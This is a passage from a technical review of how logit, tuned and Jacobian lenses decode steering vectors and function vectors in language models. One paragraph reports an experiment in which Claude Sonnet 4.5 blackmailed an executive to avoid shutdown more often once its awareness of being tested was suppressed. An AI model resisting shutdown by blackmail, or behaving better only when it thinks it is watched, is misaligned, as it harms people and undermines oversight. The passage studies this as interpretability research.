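After normalisation, b still has some influence, because it changes the length and direction of the stream that v joins. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic compared the lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In roughly the first third of the model, A was close to the identity, and nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage in predicting the output came from b. Because b cancels before normalisation, a tuned-lens reading of a steering vector at those depths should hardly differ from a logit-lens reading.

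At higher layers, the tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output from an activation, whether or not that activation has caused the output yet. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' prompts, the model must identify Mars before it can answer "red". The tuned lens already showed "red" at 38% of the model's depth and mostly missed the steps leading to it. Applied to a steering vector, the tuned lens shows what the model would probably say in texts whose activations point in the same direction. Adding the vector may have a different effect, because two things that occur together in ordinary text need not cause each other. The tuned lens is therefore the least suited of the three lenses to separating conceptual steering from a token push.

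### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026. To build it, they run the model on a thousand passages of 128 tokens from a corpus resembling its training data. For a position t, they compute how a small change in the stream at a given layer would change the final stream at t and at every later position t′. They then average these tables of slopes over positions and passages:

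J̄ = average over t, t′ ≥ t and passages of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t.

The bar distinguishes this matrix from J, the slopes of a single layer. The lens applies it before the usual final steps:

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J̄ h)).

On the prompt about the animal that spins webs, *J-Space* reports "spiders" at layer 21, well before the logit lens shows "spider". "Spiders" is at the top of the list from layer 22 to layer 24, and "legs" and "claws" follow at layer 25.

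For an added vector v, the Jacobian lens gives the token scores W_U J̄ v. Each token's score is the dot product of v with that token's row of W_U J̄, which Gurnee and colleagues call its J-lens vector. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) ranks all tokens by these scores and reports both ends of the list. Seeing both ends is useful for a steering vector because the tokens it lowers can be as informative as those it raises. The paper also rebuilds the direction as a sum of a few J-lens vectors with non-negative weights, which avoids a list full of near-synonyms.

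The J-lens estimates an average total effect. At the position of the edit, the slopes are I + M, where I is the direct effect and M is the indirect effect. At later positions, they include only indirect effects. The average mixes these, so a word at the top of a J-lens list does not show that the vector pushes that word directly. The logit lens is the special case in which J̄ = I.

Averaging can also produce a number that doesn't fit any single context well. In the two-coordinate example, the later layer has a slope of 1.5 when the first coordinate is above 1 and 0 when it is below. If a quarter of the corpus lies above the threshold, the average slope is 0.375. The lens then gives v = (2, 0) a score of 2 for "sea" and 0.75 for "harbour", counting only effects at the edited position. The actual effect on "harbour" is 3 in that quarter of the corpus and 0 far below the threshold.

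Even so, J-lens scores predict measured effects fairly well on average. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tests this in 19 models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters, by adding J-lens vectors for 300 words about halfway up each model. In 18 of the models, at least 92% of the vectors made their own word the top prediction. For all the other words, the predicted and measured changes had a mean rank correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.04 or less when the words were shuffled. Compared with these J-lens vectors, vectors built from contrasting prompts may follow the predictions less closely, since the lens may miss much of what they contain.

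### Comparing the two readings

The difference between the logit lens and the J-lens is more informative than either list alone, provided both refer to the same position. Gurnee and colleagues describe a variant of the J-lens that covers only the position of the edit and another that covers only later positions. Subtracting W_U v from the same-position reading leaves W_U M̄ v, the average indirect effect at that position. Together, the readings suggest where a word comes from:

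| Logit lens | J-lens, same position | J-lens, later positions | Likely source of the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Either | A direct push that lasts to the output |
| High | Low | Either | A direct push that later layers usually cancel |
| Low | High | Either | Later layers at the same position produce the word |
| Low | Low | High | Attention carries the edit to later tokens, where the word appears |
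| Low | Low | Low | No consistent push on the word, or one that needs a larger vector |

The comparison should use ranks because the two sets of scores are on different scales. *REVEAL* (2026) follows the released code for the lens, which sums the effects on later positions instead of averaging them as the formula above does.

The comparison is also useful only where the two lenses differ enough. In Sonnet 4.5, they agree closely in the last layers and produce little of use in the first third. Between about 38% and 58% of the depth, where steering vectors are often added, the J-lens starts to find unspoken intermediate words that the logit lens mostly misses. The lenses can differ less in other models. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looks for prompts on which Minerva-7B suppresses an answer that a lens can find inside it. Between 61% and 94% of the depth, the J-lens finds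 25 such prompts and the logit lens finds 21.

### Limits of the Jacobian lens

An outside reviewer invited by Anthropic to assess the J-lens called it more useful for generating hypotheses about what a model is doing than for confirming them. The reviewer expected it to miss some concepts and show others that are not there, because a token's average gradient only roughly matches the direction the model uses.

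Some concepts have no token of their own. Gurnee and colleagues found that "photosynthesis" appeared only as the fragment "phot". They also could not interpret some readings, or tell whether these reflected noise or unfamiliar content. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, adds that in later layers the readings converge towards the model's output. A J-lens list may also describe only a small part of a vector. Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors from prompts of the form "Tell me about [concept]", and a combination of 16 J-lens vectors accounted for a median of 6 to 7% of the concept vectors' variance.

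The averaging is a larger problem for telling conceptual steering from a token push. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* cites a finding that the J-lens favours directions whose effects grow across layers and stay consistent across contexts. A token push has a consistent effect by definition. An edit to the concept of the coast should favour "harbour", "salt" or "no" depending on the sentence, so averaging over unrelated passages makes each effect look weaker. A token push should therefore appear as a strong single word in the J-lens, though a concept that the model often names could produce the same result. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses the lens mathematically and finds that it mostly reflects predictions over a short horizon, so effects that appear much later in the text probably contribute little to the reading.

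Gurnee and colleagues encountered this ambiguity when they sorted SAE features. They measured how sharply each feature's J-lens scores peaked on a few tokens. Both features for abstract ideas and features that make the model write a particular word next had sharp peaks. For example, one feature for numerical limits had "limits", "Limit" and the Spanish "lím" at the top, but it was active on phrases such as "strictly positive", where the model was not about to write "limit". Because the word lists alone could not separate the two kinds, the researchers identified features that drive the next word by checking the text to see whether the next word was often among the feature's top ten lens tokens.

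Removing J-lens directions also doesn't show whether an effect is conceptual or a direct push on output tokens. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The share of answers that called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. They concluded that the model's awareness of being tested had helped to prevent blackmail. The invited reviewer suggested a less interesting explanation, that the edit may only have stopped the model from writing those words. The change in behaviour could then have started with a push on tokens, which altered the text the model continued from.

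### A vector for backtracking that does not spell "wait"

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) contains the clearest use of the logit lens to test a steering vector. The paper studies backtracking, in which a model working through a problem stops and tries another approach, often with the word "Wait". DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B further trained on reasoning, backtracks, but the base model does not.

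Ward and colleagues had the distilled model write out its reasoning on 300 problems and asked GPT-4o to mark the sentences that backtrack. They then ran the base model on the same texts and recorded its activations at layer 10 of 32. The steering vector is the mean activation shortly before a backtracking sentence minus the overall mean. Positions 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking gave the best results. These are usually around the start of the previous sentence, so the vector comes from text before "Wait" appears.

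They measured the effect as the share of words in the output that were "wait" or "hmm". Adding the vector to the distilled model raised this share well above the level for five baselines: the mean activation, random noise, an amplified copy of the model's own activation, and two steering vectors made from other parts of the reasoning (one from deductive steps and one from the set-up of the problem). Random noise also somewhat increased the use of "Wait", which the researchers could not explain. Adding the vector to the base model produced no backtracking.

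To check for a direct token push, Ward and colleagues computed a backtracking score:

s(v) = (W_U v) · a / ‖a‖₁.

Here a is a list with a 1 for every token that contains "wait" or "but" and a 0 for every other token, and ‖a‖₁ is the number of ones. Ignoring normalisation, the score is the average direct push on those tokens. The layer-10 vector from the base model did not have a significantly positive score. Vectors from later layers had positive scores but steered less well. Ward and colleagues concluded that the layer-10 vector captures a more abstract concept that helps cause backtracking.

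The result is good evidence against a direct push on "wait", but the score has some gaps. It leaves out "hmm", which the behavioural measure counts, so a direct push on "hmm" could go unnoticed. Taken literally, "every token that contains 'but'" also includes "button" and "distribution", and averaging over such tokens could hide a push on the few that matter. The score also doesn't correct for the vector's effect on the rest of the vocabulary. A ranked list of the top tokens, with the gain γ included, would close most of these gaps.

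The inference from "no direct push" to "abstract concept" is weaker. Further training may have trained the later layers of the distilled model to turn this direction into "Wait" regardless of the preceding text. The edit would then push the token indirectly, and the score would still be near zero. This explanation fits the base model's failure to backtrack as well as Ward and colleagues' explanation does. That failure is also weak evidence against a direct push, since "Wait" is presumably much rarer in the base model's output and could stay rare despite the push.

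The generated text offers weak evidence of a direct push on the token "wait". Ward and colleagues checked how often GPT-4o agreed that a sentence containing "wait" was backtracking. It agreed in 63% of cases without steering and 48% at the highest steering strength, so steering raised the share of these sentences that GPT-4o did not count as a change of approach. GPT-4o may have been too strict, because the researchers themselves judged about 83% of the sentences with the keyword to be real backtracking. However, they do not break that figure down by steering strength.

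The J-lens, which appeared a year after their paper, could narrow the possible explanations. If "wait" ranked high for this vector in a same-position J-lens fitted to the distilled model, but not in one fitted to the base model, that would mean the reasoning training had created a route from the vector to the word. A low rank in both would be harder to interpret, because the vector works at moderate strengths but not at small ones, and the J-lens describes only the effects of small changes.

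### Readable and unreadable vectors in one model

Wang, Engels and colleagues found both readable and unreadable vectors in Gemma 3 12B. They studied models that generalise surprisingly far from training on a narrow task. For example, a model trained always to choose the safe option can later describe itself as cautious. They trained a small LoRA adapter on a single layer and found that it added nearly the same direction to every token, so it worked much like a steering vector. They averaged this direction and read it with the logit lens.

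For the safety task at layer 22, the top ten tokens included "cautious", "cautions", "lowering" and words for reduction in Chinese, Kannada and Russian. In a second task, the model had to work out from distances and compass directions that "City 12345" stood for Tokyo. The top tokens for that task's layer 15 vector included "teger", "URI" and "engender", and none had an obvious connection with Tokyo.

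The safety vector's top words are related and the Tokyo vector's are a jumble, but the two vectors have about the same direct effect on their top words. Both had unit length, and the top scores were 0.08 for safety and 0.07 for Tokyo. These scores don't support the inference that the safety vector pushes words while the Tokyo vector carries a concept. "Clarinet" also made the safety list, with the same rounded score as "cautious", so a direct push should promote both words about equally. A plausible explanation for the readable list is that the safety vector lies near a direction that later layers use for caution, and that this direction happens to resemble the words for it.

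The position of the edit also matters. When Wang, Engels and colleagues trained steering vectors for these tasks without an adapter, they added the safety vector at the last token before the answer, where a direct push could change the answer. They added the Tokyo vector only at the city's code name. From there it can affect a later answer only through attention, so the logit lens would not show its effect even if all the vector did was make the model say "Tokyo" later. The J-lens for later positions would be the right one to use.

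Wang, Engels and colleagues added these trained vectors to the output of an MLP, which Gemma normalises before adding it to the residual stream. Multiplying such a vector by W_U skips this normalisation, so the top tokens may differ from those that the edit pushes once it has entered the stream.

### What later layers do to the vector

Later layers can turn an unreadable vector into a push on fixed words, and experiments by Sinii and colleagues on trained reasoning vectors suggest that this happens. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they measured the average change that each vector produced in the final layer's residual stream. Vectors added at different layers produced similar changes, except for the one added at the last layer. Most of these vectors therefore push much the same tokens on average, whatever a lens shows at the layer where each is added. This does not yet prove a token push, because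 the average does not show how much the effect varies between contexts.

Applying W_U to this measured change gives a better word list than any lens, because the change includes every later layer's actual response at the strength used. Measuring the change takes two runs of the model per prompt, and the result describes the vector's effect on those prompts only.

A readable vector can mislead in the opposite way. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) trained one vector for each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school mathematics problems, then had a language model group the 50 tokens closest to each vector. The tokens for layer 30 included "because", "therefore" and "however", which fits a direct push shortly before the output. Those for layer 17 included "correctness", "precision" and "confirmation", and those for layer 2 included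 programming terms and the names of people and places.

The researchers interpret the words at layer 17 as a sign that the model checks its steps there, but the list would look the same if the vector only made those words more likely and no later layer used it to check a calculation. Their interpretation of layer 2 is even weaker. They suggest that the model draws on similarities between code and mathematical notation, and that names appear because the problems contain names. A language model asked to find themes among 50 tokens will usually find some, so a random vector of the same length would have been a useful control.

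Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues acknowledge that later layers may modify the signal, so a logit-lens reading can conflict with the final output. In the extreme case, a later layer erases the signal. Suppose a later layer in the two-coordinate example subtracts the first coordinate from itself, setting it to zero. Adding v = (2, 0) still has a direct effect of +2 on the logit of "sea", which the logit lens shows correctly, but the indirect effect through the later layer is −2, so the final logit does not change.

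This is a known weakness of direct logit attribution, which credits each part of a model with W_U times whatever it writes to the stream. If one layer writes something for temporary use and a later layer removes it, the method credits the first with promoting a word and the second with suppressing it, though neither has any net influence on that word. The layers in between may still have used the temporary content. To check for erasure, a researcher can subtract the unedited stream from the edited one at each layer and see how much of v remains.

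Erasure by later layers casts doubt on readings that show a direct push, but not on readings that show none. The layer-10 vector of Ward and colleagues had no significant direct push on "wait", so later layers had nothing to erase, and the finding that the vector does not work by such a push still holds. Their vectors from later layers had positive scores, but the layers after them may have cancelled part of the push. That could explain why those vectors steered less well, but another possible explanation is that a vector added late has fewer layers left to act through.

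## Vectors that steer well but cannot be read as words

Ward and colleagues' backtracking vector steers a model without directly pushing the expected words. Function vectors provide many more cases to study. A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt, an ability called in-context learning. For example, after "hot: cold, tall: short, big:" it continues with "small". A function vector is a steering vector taken from such prompts that makes the model perform the task without the examples. Each task has known right answers, so researchers can check whether the vector pushes those answers directly.

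### Two ways to extract a function vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built their vectors from attention heads. For each task, they ran prompts with ten correct examples and averaged every head's output at the last token. They then ran prompts with the answers shuffled among the examples, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. In these runs they replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the correct prompts and measured

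effect of a head = P(right answer with the replacement) − P(right answer without it).

They ranked the heads by this effect, averaged over prompts and tasks. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, they kept the top ten of 448 heads. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task's prompts.

Todd and colleagues gave the model prompts that contained only a query word and added the vector at the last token, about a third of the way through the model's layers. Over six tasks, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. These figures include only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten examples. Adding the average of the whole residual stream instead raised GPT-J's accuracy to only 9.5%, so selecting heads makes a large difference.

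The sum uses raw averages, so it also contains anything these heads output on every prompt of the same format. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) addresses this by using each head's deviation from its average output on ordinary text.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) used the more common mean-difference recipe, with 15 prompts in each set. The first set contains correct examples of the task. The method section describes the second set as prompts with incorrect examples, but the appendix describes it as the same queries with no examples. If the appendix is right, the vector includes every effect of adding examples, including the expectation of a short answer.

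### Rebuilding a vector from its words

When Todd and colleagues decoded their GPT-J vectors with the logit lens, the top tokens for many of them looked like lists of answers. For the country-capital vector, they were "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid". The antonym vector decoded to words about reversal, such as "counterpart" and "negate", and the English-French vector decoded to nonsense.

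To test whether these words explain the effect, they used optimisation to find a new vector with nearly the same logit-lens probabilities as the original. One version matched only the top 100 tokens, and another matched the whole vocabulary. The table shows accuracy on prompts without examples.

| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
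| Capitalize | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country-capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English-French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present-past | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular-plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

For most tasks, a vector that promotes the same top words as the steering vector does not reproduce its effect. Country capitals are a partial exception, perhaps because promoting many capitals at once still allows the model to output the one that fits the country.

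However, the logit lens normalises the vector before reading it, so the word list contains no information about the vector's length, and a rebuilt vector could fail the test because it is too long or too short. The last column is also hard to interpret. The vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and the vector only a few thousand coordinates. Matching every token exactly would nearly determine the vector's direction, so the column mostly measures how well the optimisation recovered the original vector.

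Todd and colleagues' comparison of layers is stronger evidence against a direct push. A vector's direct effect is roughly the same wherever it is added to the residual stream, but their vectors had almost no effect on accuracy when added in the last third or so of the model. The direct effect alone therefore does little, and most of the effect of vectors added earlier must come from how later layers process them.

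### Promoted words that change with the query

An indirect effect could still be a fixed push, so we also need to check whether the promoted words depend on the query. Todd and colleagues argue that no fixed offset between word embeddings can turn "big" into "small" and also "small" into "big". A similar argument applies to logits. Suppose the unsteered model tends to repeat the query. A fixed push would have to favour "small" over "big" when the query is "big" and do the reverse when the query is "small", so it can get at most one of the two right. GPT-J's score of 48.2% on antonyms is too low to rule out a fixed push by itself.

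The changes in individual tokens are more convincing evidence that the vector does not just add a fixed push to the logits. When the query was "South Africa", the country-capital vector raised the log-probability of "Pret", the start of "Pretoria", by 4.7 and that of "London" by 1.3, a difference of 3.4. When the query was "Syria", "Damascus" gained 4.9 and "London" gained 2.2. "Pret" was not among the five largest gains, the smallest of which was 3.8, so it gained at most 1.6 more than "London". A fixed push would make the difference between "Pret" and "London" the same for both queries.

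Different vectors also produce different outputs for the same query. Given only "December" or "z", GPT-J repeats it. With a vector for the next item in a sequence, it outputs "January" and "a", and with a vector for the previous item, "November" and "y". These are a few selected examples, but they fit the definition of conceptual steering well.

### Steerable but not decodable

Nadaf wanted to explain why steering sometimes fails, and expected to find tasks where the logit lens could decode the answer but the vector could not make the model produce it. The study covers 12 tasks in base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Each task has eight templates, or wordings, such as "The capital of {X} is" and "capital({X}) =".

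For each template, Nadaf tried the vector at every layer and at strengths from 0.5 to 5, and kept the best accuracy. The logit lens counted as successful on a prompt if the first token of the answer was among its ten highest-scoring tokens. Nadaf again kept the best layer. With a threshold of 0.10 for both measures, the 72 combinations of task and model divided as follows:

| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
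|---|---|---|
| Logit lens succeeds | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens fails | 10 | 1 |

Nadaf's main example is country capitals in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, where steering reached an accuracy of 0.880 and the lens never exceeded 0.056. Steering usually worked best at early layers (2 to 8 in Llama), while the lens found answers only near the end of the model.

The vectors themselves were also unreadable. When Nadaf applied the logit lens to them, even those with steering accuracies above 0.90 gave fragments such as "deo", "aber" and "aday". In every model, fewer than 4% of the top 50 tokens on average were correct answers to the task. The exception was the task of naming a word's first letter, whose vectors mostly promoted single characters.

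These word lists are good evidence that most of the vectors do not push the answers directly. Comparing steering with the lens gives much weaker evidence because the lens readings come from runs without the vector. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own output, so a low reading there means the unsteered model was unlikely to begin with the answer. Llama gave the right capital in only 8% of these runs. A "steerable but not decodable" case may therefore only mean that the vector made the model give an answer it would not have given otherwise.

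### What the lens finds after steering

Nadaf also applied the lens to steered runs. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, steering raised the share of prompts with a readable object colour from 0.012 to 0.918. In the base Llama, the figure for country capitals did not exceed 0.078 at any later layer. Nadaf concludes that Mistral's vectors write information about the answer into the stream, while those in Llama and Gemma change attention or MLP computations without leaving a trace that the lens can detect.

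That explanation cannot account for the Llama result, because a vector can only change the output by changing the final stream, where the lens gives exactly the model's next-token prediction. More likely, the results differ because the two measures have different criteria. Steering succeeds if the answer appears anywhere in the first five generated tokens, while the lens is checked only for the answer's first token in the next position. If the model writes "the city of Paris", steering succeeds and the lens can fail at every layer.

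This mismatch could explain nearly all of the reported 82-point gap, provided that both measurements used the same steering strength. Nadaf's models always pick the most likely token, so an answer that starts immediately has its first token at the top of the final-layer reading. That reading never exceeded 0.078, so at most 7.8% of answers can have started immediately with the expected token. The remaining successes, about 80 of the 88 percentage points, must have started later or with a different token, such as the same word without its leading space. Todd and colleagues avoid the problem in their main tests by scoring the first token of the answer.

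The largest gap in the study, 0.960 against 0.047, is for first letters in the instruction-tuned Llama. Two scoring choices widen it. The matching appears to ignore case, so a model that merely repeats "apple" would get credit for "a". The lens is scored on the letter without a leading space, although a space would normally follow a prompt such as "The first letter of apple is".

The difference between model families is also less clear than it appears in the main comparison. Steering hardly changed the reading for country capitals in the instruction-tuned Mistral, raising it by at most 0.078. In both Llama models, steering accuracy was higher on tasks where the reading changed more, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.82. Some of the contrast between families may come from how often each model starts with the answer, or from tokenizer differences.

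### How the counts depend on the scoring

The small number of cases in the "readable but not steerable" cell depends on how Nadaf scores steering. The paper defines success for a task by the mean accuracy over its eight templates, but the table uses the best template. For country capitals in the base Llama, the mean is 0.665 and the range is 0.22 to 0.88. Applying the stated definition to the published means, with the lens scores unchanged, gives these counts:

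| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens succeeds | 53 | 8 |
| Logit lens fails | 9 | 2 |

The two kinds of disagreement are now about equally common. Three of the eight readable but unsteerable cases involve reversing the sentiment of a sentence. For this task, Nadaf replaces the usual lens score with a choice between positive and negative. Guessing would be right about half the time, so a threshold of 0.10 is meaningless here. Removing these three cases leaves 5 that are readable but unsteerable and 9 that are steerable but unreadable. The imbalance is still in the direction Nadaf reports, but it is much smaller than the original 3 and 10.

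Lowering the lens threshold to 0.05 would also reclassify six of the ten original cases as readable, including the main example of capitals in the base Llama.

Choosing the best result favours steering, because each template is tried at eight or more strengths per layer, while the lens varies only by layer. This advantage hardly matters for an accuracy of 0.88, but it could matter for 0.10, which takes only five correct answers on 50 test prompts.

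### Two stronger decoders

Nadaf then used a tuned lens to test whether the logit lens had missed answers stored in a different form. It made only one of 14 steerable but unreadable cases readable. The count is 14 here instead of 10, possibly because this analysis scores the sentiment task differently.

Nadaf's tuned lens is weaker than the usual kind because its matrix is diagonal. It can rescale and shift each coordinate but cannot combine them, so it cannot correct for a direction that rotates between layers. Still, a full matrix would probably not have helped much. Nadaf trained the lens on unsteered runs to predict the final stream, which rarely gives the expected token in these cases. Even a perfect tuned lens would therefore rarely give that token, so the 13 remaining gaps add little evidence.

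The second decoder was a probe, a separate network trained to predict the right answer from the model's activations. It had two layers and 1,024 hidden units. Nadaf trained it on 80% of each task's inputs and tested it on the rest. Unlike the tuned lens, a probe can in principle find an answer that the model computes but does not output.

A probe can also score well without finding anything about a particular input, for example by learning which answers are common. Nadaf therefore used a control task, a method Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. Nadaf trained an identical probe on the same activations but assigned each input a random answer from the task's answer set. The activations contain no information about these random pairings, so the control's score on new inputs measures how well a probe can score just by learning the answer set. Nadaf counted an answer as decodable if the real probe's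 top-ten accuracy was at least 0.10 and exceeded the control's by at least 0.05.

For object colours, the control prevented a false positive in all six models. The real probes scored 0.82 to 0.88, but the controls scored 0.88 to 0.99. The task has only about eight possible colours, so a probe that includes all of them in its top ten will nearly always be right, whatever the object.

With this safeguard, the probe closed five of the ten original gaps. In the instruction-tuned Gemma, it found the first letter in 91% of cases, compared with 35% for the control. In the base Llama, it found capitals in 40% of cases at layer 2, compared with 13%. These results suggest that some relevant information was already in the unsteered stream, but they do not show that the function vector uses it.

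Nadaf describes the other five cases as invisible to every decoder in the study, but three of them are object colours, for which the control shows that the test cannot measure whether colour information is present. A low probe score is also weak evidence in general that information is absent. For country capitals in the base Gemma, the logit lens succeeded on 93.3% of prompts and the probe on none. The probe may have failed because many test answers never appeared in its training data, so it could not learn their tokens.

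### Instructions or answers

Nadaf concludes that function vectors encode "computational instructions", not answers. The word lists support part of this claim, since most of the vectors do not directly push the answers. But as with the backtracking vector, later layers could still turn a vector into a fixed push, for example towards capital cities.

Nadaf also finds that vectors transfer about as well between templates of different styles as between templates of the same style, and interprets this as a sign of an abstract instruction. But every template already names the task, so a vector that meant only "answer in one word, as in the examples" could work after both "The capital of France is" and "capital(France) =". Todd and colleagues' prompts contain only a query, so the task has to come from the vector, and the different answers to "December" show that it does. Their results are therefore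 better evidence that a function vector can work as an instruction.

A function vector can also contain traces of answers. The heads that Todd and colleagues selected attend mostly to the answers in the examples. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) shows in a simplified linear model that a vector extracted from prompts with such examples contains a weighted sum of their answers, which the final layer can decode into words. The paper notes that this works especially well in GPT-J, which may help explain why Todd and colleagues found lists of capitals while Nadaf, using other models and mostly earlier layers, found fragments.

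*Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) suggests that a task vector may be something between an instruction and an answer. It trains task vectors directly and finds that later layers transform them in a largely linear way. Early vectors rotate towards directions associated with the task's outputs, while later ones mainly grow in length. An early vector that cannot be read as words could therefore become a readable push on output tokens by the final layers. A purely linear response would add the same change for every query, so it could favour capitals in general but could not explain why the lead of "Pret" over "London" differs between queries. The model may combine a general push towards the right kind of answer with computation that depends on the query.

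It is unclear how far these findings generalise. Da Silva and colleagues tested steering methods, including function vectors, on up to 36 models, and many models showed no improvement. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports no success so far in using function vectors to make Gemma 3 perform tasks without examples.

A direct test of vectors like Nadaf's would pair a vector with a prompt for a different task. If the country-capital vector makes the model answer "Tokyo" after "The currency of Japan is", the vector carries the task. If the model answers "yen", the vector may only be making it answer briefly.

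## Removing the part of a vector that points at chosen words

Unlike most function vectors, some steering vectors directly promote words related to their concept, as the safety vector in Gemma 3 12B did with "cautious". The word list alone doesn't show whether the steering depends on this push. The projection test removes the part of the vector that promotes chosen words and steers with the rest.

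### How the projection works

Gupta sets out the test for vectors that target deception, in a manuscript of June 2026 that proposes experiments but reports no results. The researcher first chooses a set of tokens T, such as "lie", "trick", "true" and "honest". Let A be the matrix whose rows are the unembedding rows of these tokens, so that Av lists the direct pushes of v on them. The test replaces v with

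v⊥ = v − A⁺Av,

where A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A, the nearest thing to an inverse that a non-square matrix has. The term A⁺Av is the part of v that lies in the span of the rows, which means that it is a weighted sum of them. The remainder v⊥ is perpendicular to every row, so its direct effect on the logits in T is zero. Of all vectors with this property, it is the closest to v. For a single token with row u, the formula becomes v − (u·v / |u|²) u.

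The researcher then steers with v⊥ and computes the share of the effect that survives:

ρ = (score with v⊥ − score without steering) / (score with v − score without steering).

If an honesty score is 40 without steering, 70 with v and 64 with v⊥, then ρ = (64 − 40)/(70 − 40) = 0.8. Gupta predicts ρ near 0 if the vector works only by pushing the words in T, and between 0.5 and 1 if it works mostly through later layers.

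The rows of A must be corrected for the final normalisation. Gupta uses rows of W_U corrected for RMSNorm, holding the final stream at its value in the unedited run. Dividing by the stream's size σ does not change the span of the rows, but multiplying by the gain γ does. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, report a cosine similarity of 0.81 between raw and gain-corrected rows in Gemma 3 4B. If v pointed along a corrected row, removing the raw row would leave 1 − 0.81², or about a third, of the direct push. The correction also depends on the direction of the final stream, so an exact test would need a separate projection for each prompt.

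T cannot be the whole vocabulary, because nothing would then remain to inject. A vector v with no direct effect on any token would have to satisfy W_U v = 0. In Llama 2 7B, W_U has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns, and W_U v is the sum of the columns weighted by the coordinates of v. If W_U has full column rank, no column is a combination of the others, so this sum is zero only when v is zero. Gupta argues that trained models have full column rank in practice. Every nonzero vector therefore changes some logits directly, except one parallel to the stream itself, whose effect the final normalisation cancels. T must also stay well below 4,096 tokens, because that many independent rows would span the entire stream.

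### The vector that repeated "Imagine"

Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, used a projection to repair a vector meant to make models explain things by analogy. Xu computed the vector by subtracting the mean activation on prompts such as "Explain [concept] technically" from the mean on prompts such as "Explain [concept] using an analogy", then added it at every token position. At strength α = 1, Gemma-2-9B-IT compared opening a connection between two computers to knocking on a door, but at α = 2 it wrote "imagine" over and over.

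According to Xu, the unembedding direction for "Imagine" made up 10.27% of the vector's norm in Gemma and 7.68% in Llama-3.1-8B, and words such as "think" and "analogy" had smaller shares. Removing the directions of the problem tokens shortened the vector by only 1–5%. With the cleaned vector at α = 2, occurrences of "imagine" fell by 92% in Gemma, from 37–40 to 3–6, and by 75% in Llama, from four to one. At strengths of 0.5 to 1, the original and cleaned vectors performed about equally well, so ρ would be close to 1. On 300 test prompts, the cleaned vector raised a judge's rating of Gemma's analogies from 2.74 to 3.53 out of 5.

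Steering at ordinary strengths therefore didn't need the direct push on "Imagine", though that push probably caused much of the collapse at high strengths. This fits Taimeskhanov and colleagues' finding that a very large vector directly pushes whichever tokens it matches best. With "Imagine" removed, other tokens take its place, and at α = 3 and above the cleaned vector could make the output collapse into "Okay" or "picture". Gemma's ratings already fell from α = 1.5.

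Xu's formula also differs from Gupta's by computing the projection on each token separately and subtracting them all, so any part that the tokens share is subtracted more than once. Suppose two rows of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.5 and v equals the first row. Gupta's joint projection leaves nothing, but Xu's formula leaves minus half of the second row, which pushes both words down. Such a push could explain some of the drop in "imagine".

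### A small loss of length

Xu takes the loss of only 1–5% of the vector's length as confirmation that the direction is mostly semantic. But the removed part is perpendicular to what remains, so by Pythagoras' theorem, removing a small part shortens the vector by much less than that part's own length. Removing a part one tenth as long as the vector shortens it by 0.5%, and removing a part one quarter as long shortens it by 3%. The length of the remainder also doesn't measure its effect, since much of it may lie in directions that later layers hardly use.

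The tool-calling experiments are a counterexample. Wu, Wang and colleagues gave each model a request and a list of 15 tools, and the model had to write the name of the tool it would call. For each tool, they averaged the activations at the last prompt token over two example requests. They then subtracted one tool's average from another's to get a steering vector from the first tool to the second. They did this for all 210 ordered pairs of tools and tested each vector on a new request.

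In one version, every tool name began with a different token. At the last layer, the vectors switched the call to the intended tool in 187 pairs in Gemma 3 4B, 188 in Qwen 3 4B and 165 in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers then removed the direction that separates the two names' first tokens. Its average cosine similarity with the steering vector was 0.13 to 0.25, so removing it shortened the vector by about 1 to 3%, and they scaled the remainder back up. The number of switches fell to 1, 2 and 1. Removing a part no larger than the one Xu removed eliminated nearly all of these vectors' effect.

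### The same test at different layers

Wu, Wang and colleagues also removed the directions for all fifteen tool names at once, using the original list of tools. The table gives the number of pairs, out of 210, in which the call switched.

| Model | Middle layer, full vector | Middle layer, remainder | Last layer, full vector | Last layer, remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 91 | 91 | 120 | 1 |
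| Qwen 3 4B | 122 | 112 | 148 | 2 |
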